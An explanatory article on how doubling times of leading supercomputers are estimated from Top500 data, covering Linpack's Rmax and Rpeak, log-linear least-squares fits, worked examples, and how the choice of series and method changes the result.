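# Doubling times of leading supercomputers: what log-linear fits to Top500 data can and cannot show

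## The Top500 list and the numbers it reports

The Top500 ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose owners or makers submit a benchmark result. It has come out every June and November since 1993, for a total of 68 editions, all based on the same test. Researchers often summarize this record as a doubling time, the time performance takes to double at a constant rate of growth. Doubling times make it easy to compare the growth of supercomputer performance with other trends, such as growth in the number of transistors on a chip or the computing power behind AI models. Forecasters can also use them to extend a trend and estimate when a machine of a given speed will exist.

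### How the list began and how a machine gets on it

The list grew out of yearly counts of the supercomputers from each major manufacturer, which Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim in Germany published from 1986 (TOP500, *Introduction and Objectives*). At first there was little doubt about what to count. Supercomputers were vector machines, whose hardware applies a single instruction to a whole row of numbers, and only a few companies such as Cray, Fujitsu and NEC made them. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) describes how smaller vector machines then came onto the market, along with massively parallel machines that combine large numbers of simpler processors. By the end of the decade, a simple count no longer worked because it lumped together systems of vastly different size.

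Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier gave up on a fixed definition and ranked machines by measured speed. They chose the number 500 as a practical guess. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, they knew of at least several hundred vector supercomputers in the world and were fairly sure there were fewer than a thousand. They gathered entries with a questionnaire to manufacturers and computing experts, and presented the result at a seminar in Mannheim in June 1993. They expected to stop there, but became curious about how much the ranking would change in five months and compiled a second list for a conference in Portland, Oregon, that November. Strohmaier built a new database for it that could follow machines over time, in case they decided to continue.

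Entry to the list is voluntary, and some operators of very large machines don't take part. An owner or manufacturer fills in a form with the machine's type, location, processors and memory, and reports its benchmark result. The rules in TOP500 (2026) set a deadline of October 24 for the November 2026 edition and required the machine to be in place by November 1. The editors cross-check submissions and contact a random sample of sites to verify them. They reject any machine whose main purpose is to rank high on the list, and they limit how many systems a vendor can enter from its own premises.

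Some figures on the list do not come from tests of the machines listed. TOP500 explains that when the editors lack a result for a system, they use the performance of the next smaller system of the same model, and that in a few cases they have interpolated between two measured sizes or scaled a result by clock speed. These estimates matter more for the lower ranks, where many sites own near-identical machines, than for the record-holders at the top.

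### What Linpack measures

The editors rank machines by Rmax, the speed they achieve on the Linpack benchmark. The unit is the flop/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation adds or multiplies two numbers that can include fractions, here at a precision of 64 bits, or about 16 significant digits. A gigaflop/s is 10⁹ of these per second, a teraflop/s 10¹², a petaflop/s 10¹⁵ and an exaflop/s 10¹⁸.

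Linpack became a benchmark more or less by accident. It began as an appendix to a 1979 software manual, with a table of timings for 23 computers to help users estimate how long their own problems would take. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra kept adding machines, "more as a hobby than anything else", according to TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*. By the early 1990s Linpack had far more published results than any rival. Strohmaier and colleagues recall that the best-known alternative would have covered no more than 40 percent of the systems they wanted to rank.

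The task is to solve n linear equations in n unknowns, where n is large and nearly every unknown appears in every equation. The machine uses a version of the elimination method taught in school. It subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown from them, then does the same with the second unknown, and so on. Removing the first unknown changes about n² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction, so this round takes about 2n² operations. The next round works on a slightly smaller block and takes about 2(n − 1)². All the rounds together take about 2n³/3. The machine then works back through the simplified equations to find the unknowns, which takes about 2n² more operations.

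Rmax is this total divided by the running time t. Kogge and Resnick (2013), in *Yearly Update*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, set out the calculation, which in symbols is:

Rmax = (2n³/3 + 2n²) / t

A computer that solves 1,000 equations in one second scores about 0.67 gigaflop/s. Operators can try as many problem sizes as they like and submit the best result. They normally choose the largest problem that fits in memory, because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of equations while the data grow only with the square. On larger problems, processors therefore spend more of their time calculating and less waiting for data.

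The present No. 1, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, has an Rmax of 2.198 exaflop/s. The June 2026 data file by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) gives its n as 37,647,359. By the formula, a problem of that size requires about 3.56 × 10²² operations, which take LineShine 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours. The coefficients alone fill 11.3 petabytes at eight bytes each. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the machine's total memory as roughly 13 petabytes.

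One feature of the formula has consequences for anyone who uses the list to study progress. Nobody counts the operations that the machine really performs. If a programmer found a method that needed fewer of them, the running time would fall, the formula would still credit the machine with the full 2n³/3, and Rmax would go up with no change in the hardware. The rules therefore prescribe the method. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* names three forbidden shortcuts:

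- fast matrix multiplication, such as Strassen's method, which gets by with fewer operations
- solving the equations at a lower precision and then refining the answer
- imitating 64-bit arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic

Allowing lower precision would make a large difference. On a companion benchmark that allows it, LineShine reached 7.92 exaflop/s, 3.6 times its Rmax. Because the rules for Rmax bar such shortcuts, its growth reflects bigger and better machines and better tuning of the permitted method. It leaves out progress in algorithms, which Strohmaier and colleagues say the list cannot be used to study.

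A scientist should not expect an ordinary program to reach Rmax, because Linpack is very regular work that suits most supercomputers well. LineShine ranks first on HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on moving data in and out of memory, but it reaches only 22 petaflop/s there, or 1 percent of its Rmax.

### Peak speed and cores

Besides Rmax, the list gives Rpeak, a machine's theoretical maximum speed. Rpeak is the number of floating-point operations that all of the machine's arithmetic units could complete in one clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cycles per second. The list also gives the number of cores. A core is a processing unit that can carry out its own sequence of instructions, although what the list counts as a core has changed over the years.

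Rpeak needs no test run, only a specification sheet. LineShine consists of 45,360 processor chips with 304 cores each, which makes 13,789,440 cores. They run at 1.55 gigahertz, or 1.55 billion cycles per second. Dongarra puts the peak of one chip at 60.3 teraflop/s, and this works out at 128 operations per core per cycle. Multiplying the three numbers gives the official Rpeak:

13,789,440 × 1.55 × 10⁹ × 128 ≈ 2.736 × 10¹⁸ flop/s

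A machine's efficiency on Linpack is its Rmax divided by its Rpeak. LineShine's efficiency is 80 percent, which is high for a machine of its size. El Capitan, the American system that LineShine pushed into second place, reaches 64 percent, based on the figures in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). El Capitan has the higher Rpeak, at 2.821 exaflop/s, so it would still be first if the list ranked machines by theoretical speed.

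### From the first No. 1 to the present one

LineShine first appeared on the list in June 2026, at the top, and TOP500 (2026) reports that the first ten places were unchanged in November. The first machine to hold the top position, in June 1993, was the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, built by Thinking Machines. Its figures below come from TOP500's *CM-5/1024*, except the efficiency and running time, which follow from the formulas above.

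| | CM-5 | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Reached No. 1 | June 1993 | June 2026 |
| Rmax | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s |
| Rpeak | 131 gigaflop/s | 2.736 exaflop/s |
| Efficiency | 46% | 80% |
| Processors or cores | 1,024 | 13,789,440 |
| Clock rate | 32 megahertz | 1.55 gigahertz |
| Equations in the test | 52,224 | 37,647,359 |
| Running time | about 27 minutes | about 4.5 hours |

LineShine is about 37 million times as fast as the CM-5. This ratio is the product of four factors that can be calculated from the table. LineShine has about 13,500 times as many cores, and each core runs 48 times as many cycles per second and does 32 times as much arithmetic per cycle (128 operations against 4). The machine also reaches 1.76 times as large a share of its theoretical speed on Linpack. Much of the increase therefore comes from the machine's size, and only part from faster components.

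By November 1993, a Japanese machine, Fujitsu's Numerical Wind Tunnel, had replaced the CM-5 in first place with 124.5 gigaflop/s, more than twice the CM-5's speed. The slowest entry on the November 2026 list is about 48,000 times as fast as the CM-5, running at 2.857 petaflop/s according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

### Why steady growth becomes a straight line

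Numbers this far apart are hard to show on an ordinary chart. If the chart were one metre tall, with LineShine at the top edge, the CM-5 would sit 27 nanometres above the bottom, and most of the machines in between would also be too low to see. Charts of the Top500 therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 gigaflop/s takes up as much room as the step from 1 to 10 exaflop/s. Strohmaier and colleagues use such a scale to fit the list's first 22 years on one chart, with an axis that runs from 100 megaflop/s (a tenth of a gigaflop/s) to 100 petaflop/s.

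A logarithmic scale does more than save space. Take an imaginary computer centre whose fastest machine doubles in speed every year:

| Year | Speed (gigaflop/s) | Gain on the year before | Natural logarithm of speed | Gain in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 2.303 | |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 2.996 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 3.689 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 4.382 | 0.693 |

The speeds form a curve that keeps getting steeper, because each year's gain is twice the last. The logarithms rise by 0.693 every year, so they lie on a straight line.

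The same holds for any constant percentage. If speed starts at S and grows by a factor C each year, then after k years it is S × C^k. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(S × C^k) = ln S + k × ln C

This is a straight line in k that starts at ln S and rises by ln C a year. Growth of 100 percent a year means C = 2 and a slope of 0.693, while growth of 20 percent means C = 1.2 and a slope of 0.182. Charts more often use base-10 logarithms, which shrink the starting value and the slope by the same factor and leave the line straight.

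The line on a logarithmic chart bends when the percentage growth rate changes, which can happen even while the yearly gains are increasing. Suppose the imaginary centre had gone from 10 to 20, 35 and then 55 gigaflop/s. Its yearly gains would have risen from 10 to 15 and then 20 gigaflop/s, but its growth rate would have fallen from 100 to 75 and then 57 percent, so the line would have become less steep.

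## How a doubling time is calculated from a log-linear fit

The speed of the leading supercomputer increases unevenly. The same machine can lead the Top500 for three Novembers in a row, and its successor can then be almost three times as fast. The logarithms of the speeds therefore scatter around a straight line instead of lying on it. To calculate a doubling time, a researcher finds the line that comes closest to the points and converts its slope into months.

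### The model and its slope

The usual model for performance y at time t is

ln y = a + bt + error

The intercept a is the height of the line at time zero, and the slope b is how much the logarithm rises per unit of time. The error covers everything that puts a machine above or below the trend. Because the equation uses the logarithm of speed, each error corresponds to a ratio between the machine's speed and the trend at that date. A machine with an error of 0.693 is twice as fast as the trend, and one with an error of −0.693 is half as fast.

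*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to measure progress in graphics processors, the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. In the paper, the model is an exponential curve, y = αe^(βt), where β is the slope of ln(y) against time t.

Like most researchers, they choose the line by least squares. For any candidate line, each data point has a residual, the vertical gap between the point and the line. The best line is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Its slope and intercept are

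b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(ln yᵢ − m) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

a = m − b × t̄

Here t̄ is the average date, m is the average of the logarithms, and Σ means adding up over all the data points.

For example, the imaginary computer centre whose growth slowed had speeds of 10, 20, 35 and 55 gigaflop/s in years 0 to 3. The natural logarithms of these speeds are 2.303, 2.996, 3.555 and 4.007. The average date is 1.5 and the average logarithm is 3.215. Each point's distance from the average date is multiplied by its distance from the average logarithm, and the four products add up to 2.837. The squared distances from the average date add up to 5. The slope is therefore 2.837 / 5 = 0.567 a year, or growth of 76 percent a year. The fit summarises the centre's falling growth rates as this single rate.

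A fit to the raw speeds would depend almost entirely on the newest machines. A 10 percent miss for the fastest machine of November 2013 would be 3.4 petaflop/s, more than the full speed of any machine on the list before 2011. On a logarithmic scale, a 10 percent miss counts the same in 1993 as in 2013.

The unit of performance does not affect the slope. Multiplying every speed by a constant c adds ln c to every logarithm and to their average, so each logarithm's difference from the average stays the same, and so does b. Only the intercept changes, by ln c. If the imaginary centre reports its speeds in teraflop/s, each number is 1,000 times smaller, and the intercept falls by ln 1,000, or 6.908, from 2.364 to −4.544. Changing the date that counts as time zero also changes only the intercept. Changing the unit of time does change the slope, which is 12 times as large per year as per month.

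### From slope to doubling time

Performance on the fitted line has doubled when its logarithm has risen by ln 2. At b per unit of time, this takes

T = ln 2 / b

The doubling time T is in the unit of time used for b. For the imaginary centre, T is 0.693 / 0.567 = 1.22 years, or 14.7 months.

With b per year and T in months, the conversions to and from the yearly growth factor C are

C = e^b = 2^(12/T)

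T = 12 × ln 2 / ln C

Some researchers use base-2 logarithms, which save a step. A rise of 1 in a base-2 logarithm is one doubling, so the slope is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time in years is 1 divided by the slope.

| Doubling time (months) | Slope (natural log, per year) | Growth factor per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.693 | 2.00 | 1,024-fold |
| 13 | 0.640 | 1.90 | 601-fold |
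| 18 | 0.462 | 1.59 | 102-fold |
| 24 | 0.347 | 1.41 | 32-fold |
| 36 | 0.231 | 1.26 | 10-fold |

At the top of this table, small differences in doubling time have a large effect over a decade. Increasing the doubling time from 12 to 13 months reduces the growth factor by about two fifths.

Del Sozzo and colleagues report most of their results as percentages. For example, they find that the memory size of each year's best chip grew by 29.8 percent a year. That is a growth factor of 1.298 and a slope of ln 1.298 = 0.261, which gives a doubling time of 2.66 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also convert the uncertainty. If s is the standard error of the slope b, the standard error of the doubling time is approximately (ln 2 / b²) × s. The relative errors are about equal, so a 5 percent uncertainty in the slope gives an uncertainty of about 5 percent in the doubling time.

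To find one doubling time for several periods, it is safer to combine the slopes and then convert the result than to average the doubling times. Suppose performance doubles every 12 months for ten years and then every 24 months for another ten. It doubles ten times in the first decade and five times in the second, or once every 16 months on average over the 240 months. Averaging 12 and 24 would give 18 months, which is too long. Averaging the slopes gives the correct result when the periods are equally long, as they are here.

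### The Plymouth University study

*Moore's Law*, a 2014 paper by Domaille, Hughes and two fellow students at Plymouth University in England, applied the method to the three fastest machines on each twice-yearly Top500 list from 1993 to 2013. It fitted separate lines to the natural logarithms of Rmax, Rpeak and the number of cores. The growth factors in the last column follow from the slopes of these lines.

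| | Slope per month | Intercept | R-squared | Doubling time (months) | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rmax | 0.05349 | 3.439 | 0.9796 | 12.96 | 1.90 |
| Rpeak | 0.05248 | 3.926 | 0.9812 | 13.21 | 1.88 |
| Cores | 0.03129 | 5.767 | 0.845 | 22.15 | 1.46 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the fitted line accounts for. Measured and theoretical speed both doubled about every 13 months and stayed close to their lines. Core counts grew more slowly and scattered more widely around theirs.

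The students also noticed steps in their charts, with sudden jumps followed by flat periods. The steps were clearest for the No. 1 machines, and the students attributed them to new technology that becomes available every few years. Averaging the three machines on each list did not remove the steps, but the students expected that averaging the top ten would make them less distinct.

The paper gives its unit of performance as the teraflop/s, but the intercepts only make sense in gigaflop/s. An intercept of 3.439 means that the Rmax line starts at e^3.439, or about 31 units, in the middle of 1993. The third-fastest machine in November 1993 ran at 30.4 gigaflop/s (TOP500, 1993), so 31 gigaflop/s is a sensible starting point for a line through the top three. No machine reached 31 teraflop/s until Japan's Earth Simulator in 2002. The error doesn't affect the doubling times, because converting to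 teraflop/s would change the intercept to −3.469 but not the slope.

The other error is in the number of data points, given as 63. That would be right for one list a year, but three machines on each of 42 lists make 126. The students used the number only to look up how strong a correlation must be before it is unlikely to be chance, and they found a threshold of about 0.25. The threshold would be lower with 126 points, but the weakest of their three correlations, for cores, is 0.92 (the square root of 0.845), which is well above 0.25.

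### The No. 1 machine of each November

A fit to one machine a year is small enough to work out by hand. The table below gives the Rmax of the No. 1 system on every November list and its base-2 logarithm. Consecutive years with the same Rmax share a row.

| November | No. 1 system | Rmax (gigaflop/s) | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 124.5 | 6.960 |
| 1994, 1995 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 170.4 | 7.413 |
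| 1996 | CP-PACS | 368.2 | 8.524 |
| 1997, 1998 | ASCI Red | 1,338 | 10.386 |
| 1999 | ASCI Red | 2,379.6 | 11.217 |
| 2000 | ASCI White | 4,938 | 12.270 |
| 2001 | ASCI White | 7,226 | 12.819 |
| 2002, 2003 | Earth Simulator | 35,860 | 15.130 |
| 2004 | BlueGene/L | 70,720 | 16.110 |
| 2005, 2006 | BlueGene/L | 280,600 | 18.098 |
| 2007 | BlueGene/L | 478,200 | 18.867 |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 1,105,000 | 20.076 |
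| 2009 | Jaguar | 1,759,000 | 20.746 |
| 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 2,566,000 | 21.291 |
| 2011 | K computer | 10,510,000 | 23.325 |
| 2012 | Titan | 17,590,000 | 24.068 |
| 2013, 2014, 2015 | Tianhe-2 | 33,862,700 | 25.013 |
| 2016, 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93,010,000 | 26.471 |
| 2018 | Summit | 143,500,000 | 27.096 |
| 2019 | Summit | 148,600,000 | 27.147 |
| 2020, 2021 | Fugaku | 442,010,000 | 28.720 |
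| 2022 | Frontier | 1,102,000,000 | 30.037 |
| 2023 | Frontier | 1,194,000,000 | 30.153 |
| 2024 | El Capitan | 1,742,000,000 | 30.698 |
| 2025 | El Capitan | 1,809,000,000 | 30.753 |
| 2026 | LineShine | 2,198,000,000 | 31.034 |

The values up to 2014 come from a table by Strohmaier and colleagues. The column is labelled in gigaflop/s, but the numbers are in teraflop/s, as the entry of 0.1245 for the Numerical Wind Tunnel shows. The later values come from the lists and the editors' notes on them, including TOP500's *November 2018* (2018), *November 2019* (2019), *November 2020* (2020) and *November 2025* (2025).

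A few of these numbers differ in other records. The original lists have 124.0 gigaflop/s for 1993, and TOP500 (1994) has 170.0 where Strohmaier and colleagues have 170.4. With the rounder numbers, the doubling time for 1993–2013 would be the same to one decimal place. *Fastest supercomputer by year*, an online table, still shows El Capitan at 1.742 exaflop/s in 2025, although its operators had remeasured it at 1.809 by that November.

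Our World in Data's *Computational capacity of the fastest supercomputers* uses the highest Rmax from each year's two lists. This gives the same series as using only the November lists, because the top speed has never been lower in November than in the previous June.

### Fitting 1993–2013 step by step

The period from 1993 to 2013 has 21 November lists, with 2003 in the middle. Counting time in years from 2003 makes the dates run from −10 to 10 and their average zero. The bottom of the slope formula is then the sum of the squares of these numbers:

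2 × (1² + 2² + … + 10²) = 770

Pairing each year with the one equally far from 2003 on the other side simplifies the numerator of the formula. A pair k years either side of 2003 contributes k times the difference between its two logarithms, and that difference is the number of doublings from the earlier year to the later one.

| k | Years | Doublings between them | k × doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
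| 1 | 2002 and 2004 | 0.980 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 2001 and 2005 | 5.279 | 10.56 |
| 3 | 2000 and 2006 | 5.828 | 17.48 |
| 4 | 1999 and 2007 | 7.650 | 30.60 |
| 5 | 1998 and 2008 | 9.690 | 48.45 |
| 6 | 1997 and 2009 | 10.360 | 62.16 |
| 7 | 1996 and 2010 | 12.767 | 89.37 |
| 8 | 1995 and 2011 | 15.912 | 127.30 |
| 9 | 1994 and 2012 | 16.655 | 149.90 |
| 10 | 1993 and 2013 | 18.053 | 180.53 |
| | | **Total** | **717.3** |

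The slope is 717.3 / 770 = 0.932 doublings a year. The doubling time is 1 / 0.932 = 1.073 years, or 12.9 months, and the annual growth factor is 2^0.932 = 1.91.

The intercept is the average of the 21 logarithms, because the average date is zero. It comes to 15.397, so the fitted line is

log₂ y = 15.397 + 0.932 × (year − 2003)

This line puts the fastest machine of November 2003 at 43 teraflop/s, but the actual No. 1, the Earth Simulator, ran at 36 teraflop/s.

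This result is almost the same as the 12.96 months that Domaille and colleagues got from three machines and two lists a year. Strohmaier and colleagues also fitted the November No. 1 systems and found an annual growth factor of 1.89, or a doubling time of 13.1 months. Their table runs to 2014, when Tianhe-2 was still first, with its speed unchanged. Adding that year to the calculation above lengthens the doubling time from 12.9 to 13.0 months.

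### Regression and the two-endpoint method

A quicker way to calculate a doubling time uses only the first and last values. From 1993 to 2013, the top speed rose by a factor of about 272,000, or 18.05 doublings. Dividing 240 months by 18.05 gives 13.3 months, close to the 12.9 months from regression.

The two methods disagree more for the years since 2013, when growth was much slower. Between Tianhe-2 in November 2013 and LineShine in November 2026, the top speed rose 65-fold, which is 6.02 doublings in 156 months, or one every 25.9 months. A regression on all 14 November lists from the period gives 0.533 doublings a year, or one every 22.5 months. Extrapolated over ten years, a doubling time of 22.5 months gives 40-fold growth, compared with 25-fold for 25.9 months.

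The gap arises because the first machine, Tianhe-2, was 37 percent above the fitted line in 2013, while the last, LineShine, is 27 percent below it in 2026. A straight line between the two is therefore flatter than the fitted line. In the earlier period, the first and last machines were both above the fitted line, by 84 and 23 percent, so their effects partly cancelled.

Every pair of lists gives an endpoint estimate of the growth rate. The regression slope is the average of these estimates, weighted by the square of the time between the two lists.

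| Years | Doublings a year | Doubling time (months) | Weight in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 and 2026 | 0.463 | 25.9 | 37% |
| 2014 and 2025 | 0.522 | 23.0 | 27% |
| 2015 and 2024 | 0.632 | 19.0 | 18% |
| 2016 and 2023 | 0.526 | 22.8 | 11% |
| 2017 and 2022 | 0.713 | 16.8 | 5% |
| 2018 and 2021 | 0.541 | 22.2 | 2% |
| 2019 and 2020 | 1.573 | 7.6 | 0.2% |

The endpoint method gives the first row a weight of 100 percent, and this row has the slowest growth of the seven. The other six rows shorten the doubling time in the regression. The last row shows much faster growth than the others because Fugaku replaced Summit that year and was three times as fast, but it has little weight in the regression, since its two lists are only a year apart.

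Endpoint estimates also depend heavily on the choice of dates. Tianhe-2 was No. 1 on three November lists at the same speed, so an analyst could reasonably start from the last of these lists instead of the first. Starting in 2015 lowers the endpoint estimate from 25.9 to 21.9 months, but lowers the regression estimate only from 22.5 to 21.7 months.

Regression is not always better than the endpoint method. The endpoint method gives the average of the yearly gains in the logarithm, because the values in between cancel when the gains are added up. This average is the better estimate if the series is a random walk with drift, in which every deviation is permanent and an unusually fast machine raises the starting point for all later ones. Regression is better if machines scatter around a fixed trend and an unusually fast one has no effect on the speed of its successors.

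The No. 1 series has features of both. The record never falls, so a leap is never undone, but a pause usually follows, which brings the series back towards its trend. The top speed grew more than 2.5-fold from one November to the next six times, in 1997, 2002, 2005, 2011, 2016 and 2020. After five of these leaps, it did not grow the following year. The exception was 2011, when the K computer raised the top speed fourfold and Titan was 67 percent faster still a year later.

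## Which machines and which measure go into the fit

"Leading supercomputers" can mean the fastest machine, the top three, the slowest machine on the list, or all 500 together. Researchers have fitted lines to all of these and have measured speed in different ways. Their doubling times sometimes agree closely and sometimes differ by a factor of two or more.

### The top, the bottom and the whole list

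The choice of series hardly mattered over the list's first 15 years. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the performance of the No. 1 machine, the No. 500 machine and the list average all grew about 1.91-fold a year until 2008, a doubling time of 12.9 months.

The series later grew apart. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*, compared November lists four years apart. Their growth ratios correspond to these doubling times, in months:

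| | 2010–2014 | 2014–2018 | 2018–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 16.3 |
| Top 5 combined | 13.8 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Top 15 combined | 15.5 | 22.0 | 21.4 |
| All 500 combined | 17.0 | 21.9 | 26.9 |

In the first and last periods, the No. 1 machine grew fastest and the whole list slowest. In the middle period, the four series grew at nearly the same rate.

The speed of the No. 500 machine has grown the slowest. It rose from 1.32 petaflop/s in November 2020, according to TOP500 (2020), to 2.857 petaflop/s in November 2026, doubling every 65 months. The No. 1 machine's speed doubled every 31 months over the same six years. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 2.43 to 19.57 exaflop/s, doubling every 24 months. Over ten years, these rates would multiply speed by 3.6, 14 and 32, respectively.

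The list's combined speed mostly tracks its fastest machines, because the top ten now supply half the total. It grew faster than the speed of the No. 1 machine after 2020 because more machines came close to the top speed. Fugaku was much faster than any other machine in 2020, but five machines now run at 1 exaflop/s or more.

The average has the same doubling time as the total, since dividing by 500 changes only the intercept. But the average does not describe a typical machine. The November 2026 average is 39 petaflop/s, while the 100th machine runs at 22.74 petaflop/s, so at least 400 of the 500 are below average. A fit to the logarithms of the top three machines, like the one by Domaille and colleagues, gives each rank equal weight, so its slope is the average of the slopes for ranks 1, 2 and 3.

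Which series to use depends on the purpose. A forecaster who wants to know when the first machine of a given speed will exist needs the No. 1 series. The No. 500 machine may better represent the field as a whole, as Dror Feitelson (1999) suggested in *On the Interpretation of Top500 Data*.

### How speed depends on rank and date

Feitelson (2005), in *The Supercomputer Industry in Light of the Top500 Data*, fitted separate lines to different ranks on the November lists from 1997 to 2003. Speed at rank 500 doubled every 13.5 months, and speed at rank 16 doubled every 16.6 months. The data for the very highest ranks were too noisy for an accurate estimate.

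For the No. 1 series, a regression on the same seven lists gives a doubling time of 13.3 months, but ending the fit in 2001 lengthens it to 17.8 months. The difference comes from the Earth Simulator, which arrived in 2002 with five times the speed of the previous leader. This one machine changes the estimate by more than the gap between the doubling times for ranks 16 and 500.

Feitelson linked the slower growth near the top to a limit on machine size. From 1997, the largest systems stayed at about 10,000 processors, so they could improve only by using faster processors. Smaller systems could also add more processors.

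Feitelson also joined rank and date in a single formula. At any given rank, speed doubles about every 1.15 years, or 13.8 months. Within any one list, the logarithm of speed falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of rank, with a slope of about −0.7. The 200th machine is therefore about 62 percent as fast as the 100th. Starting from a machine of known speed at rank r₀ in year t₀, the estimate for rank r in year t is

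Rmax(r, t) = Rmax(r₀, t₀) × (r₀/r)^0.7 × 2^((t − t₀)/1.15)

As an example, Feitelson used the 500th machine of 1997, which ran at 9,513 megaflop/s, to estimate the speed of the 100th machine of 2003. Moving from rank 500 to rank 100 multiplies the speed by 5^0.7, or 3.09, and six years of growth multiply it by 2^(6/1.15), or 37.2. The resulting estimate is 1,091,848 megaflop/s, 4.4 percent below the actual 1,142,000. Feitelson had estimated the constants from lists that included 2003, so the example shows how well the formula fits those lists but gives little evidence of how well it forecasts.

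The exponent is not always 0.7. In 1999, Feitelson derived an exponent of 1 from two regularities: a machine's rank number doubled every year as newer machines pushed it down the list, and the speed of the 500th machine also doubled every year. A machine at rank 250 would therefore be 500th a year later, when the 500th machine would be twice as fast as the current one. Since a machine's speed does not change, the one at rank 250 must already be twice as fast as the current 500th.

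This matched the lists of 1994 and 1995 very well, but by 2003 the exponent had fallen to 0.67, as the lower ranks caught up. Since then, the gap has widened again. From 1996 to 2003, the 100th machine was consistently about three times as fast as the 500th. On the November 2026 list, it is eight times as fast, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.29 between those two ranks.

### Counting a machine once or on every list

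Most machines appear on several lists. Benhari and colleagues put the average stay at 1.4 years, with a few machines lasting up to eight. A fit to every list therefore counts the same machine repeatedly at the same speed. The alternative is to count each machine only when it first appears. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) does this because new entries show what buyers are choosing now, while the full list includes purchases from years ago.

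The choice makes a modest difference to the No. 1 series. Eighteen machines have led the 34 November lists. The table counts each machine either in every November it led or only in the first, at its speed then.

| | Every November list | Each machine once |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–2013 | 12.9 months (21 points) | 13.1 months (12 points) |
| 2013–2026 | 22.5 months (14 points) | 24.0 months (7 points) |

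In the later period, the difference comes mainly from Tianhe-2. The machine was well above the trend in 2013, but the trend overtook it while it still led the list in 2014 and 2015. Its repeated entries for those two years pull down the early end of the fitted line, which makes the line steeper.

Counting each machine only when it first appears leaves out upgrades. BlueGene/L became almost seven times as fast between November 2004 and November 2007, and this method would miss all of that growth. The combined speed of new machines also varies widely from year to year. The 45 new machines of November 2025 had a total peak speed of 1.48 exaflop/s, according to The Next Platform. Those of a year earlier, which included El Capitan, had nearly three times as much. A line fitted to such totals would depend heavily on when a few large machines arrived.

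The growth rate at No. 500 depends largely on how many new machines join each list. They push the slowest machines off the bottom, so the speed needed to make the list rises to that of a machine that used to rank higher. Until about 2012, each list replaced about 190 machines, so the new No. 500 would have ranked roughly 310th six months earlier. In June 2026, the No. 500 machine had ranked 475th on the previous list, according to TOP500.

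The November 2026 list has 27 new machines, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever by a wide margin. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of memory and other components, which the operators of AI data centres are buying up. Supercomputer operators also keep their machines longer. In ITPro's *The long goodnight*, a member of the team behind the British supercomputer Isambard says that a three-year-old machine used to be "massively uncompetitive" but now still competes well.

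Turnover has fallen less near the top of the list. In November 2023, 36 percent of the top 25 machines were new, compared with 8 percent of the other 475, according to ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023). This helps explain why performance at the bottom of the list has grown so slowly.

### Measured and theoretical speed

In the Plymouth study, Rmax and Rpeak grew at almost the same rate. Any difference between their slopes reflects a change in efficiency, because

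ln(efficiency) = ln Rmax − ln Rpeak

The slope of the logarithm of efficiency is the difference between the two fitted slopes, 0.05349 − 0.05248 = 0.00101 a month. Efficiency on the fitted lines therefore rose by 1.2 percent a year, from 61 percent in 1993 to 78 percent in 2013.

Rmax cannot keep outgrowing Rpeak in this way, because efficiency would pass 100 percent in about 2033. Rpeak could outgrow Rmax for much longer, with efficiency falling, if manufacturers kept adding arithmetic units faster than memory and networks could supply them with data. Benhari and colleagues find that average efficiency across the list has recently declined, although the top machine's efficiency has stayed high. They attribute the decline to machines with accelerators, such as graphics processors, which take more expertise to program well than many sites have.

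Even when their long-run growth rates agree, Rmax and Rpeak can give different results for a particular year. LineShine raised the record for Rmax by 22 percent in 2026, while El Capitan kept the record for Rpeak. The ratio of Rmax to Rpeak in the current top ten ranges from 51 percent for Aurora to 82 percent for Fugaku, so a change of leader can move the two measures by different amounts.

TOP500 (2026) calculates Rpeak from the advertised clock rate, and warns that some processors can run faster. For these processors, Rpeak is too low and the calculated efficiency is too high.

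### Linpack and other workloads

A doubling time based on Linpack would mislead scientists if their own programs gained much less from new machines. Strohmaier and colleagues tested this with the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for outstanding scientific applications on supercomputers. They compared the speed of each winning program from 1993 to 2014 with the Rmax of that November's No. 1 machine. The speed of the winning programs grew 1.85-fold a year, almost as fast as the Rmax of the No. 1 machines, which grew 1.89-fold. The correlation between the logarithms of the two series was 0.99.

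The similar growth factors are better evidence than the correlation. Two series that grow steadily have a correlation near 1 on a logarithmic scale even if one doubles every year and the other every two years.

On average, the winning programs ran at half the No. 1 machine's Linpack speed. If the small gap in growth rates were real, this ratio would have fallen by about a third over the period. But it varied from 14 percent in 2003 to 160 percent in 2001, when a special-purpose machine outside the list won, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

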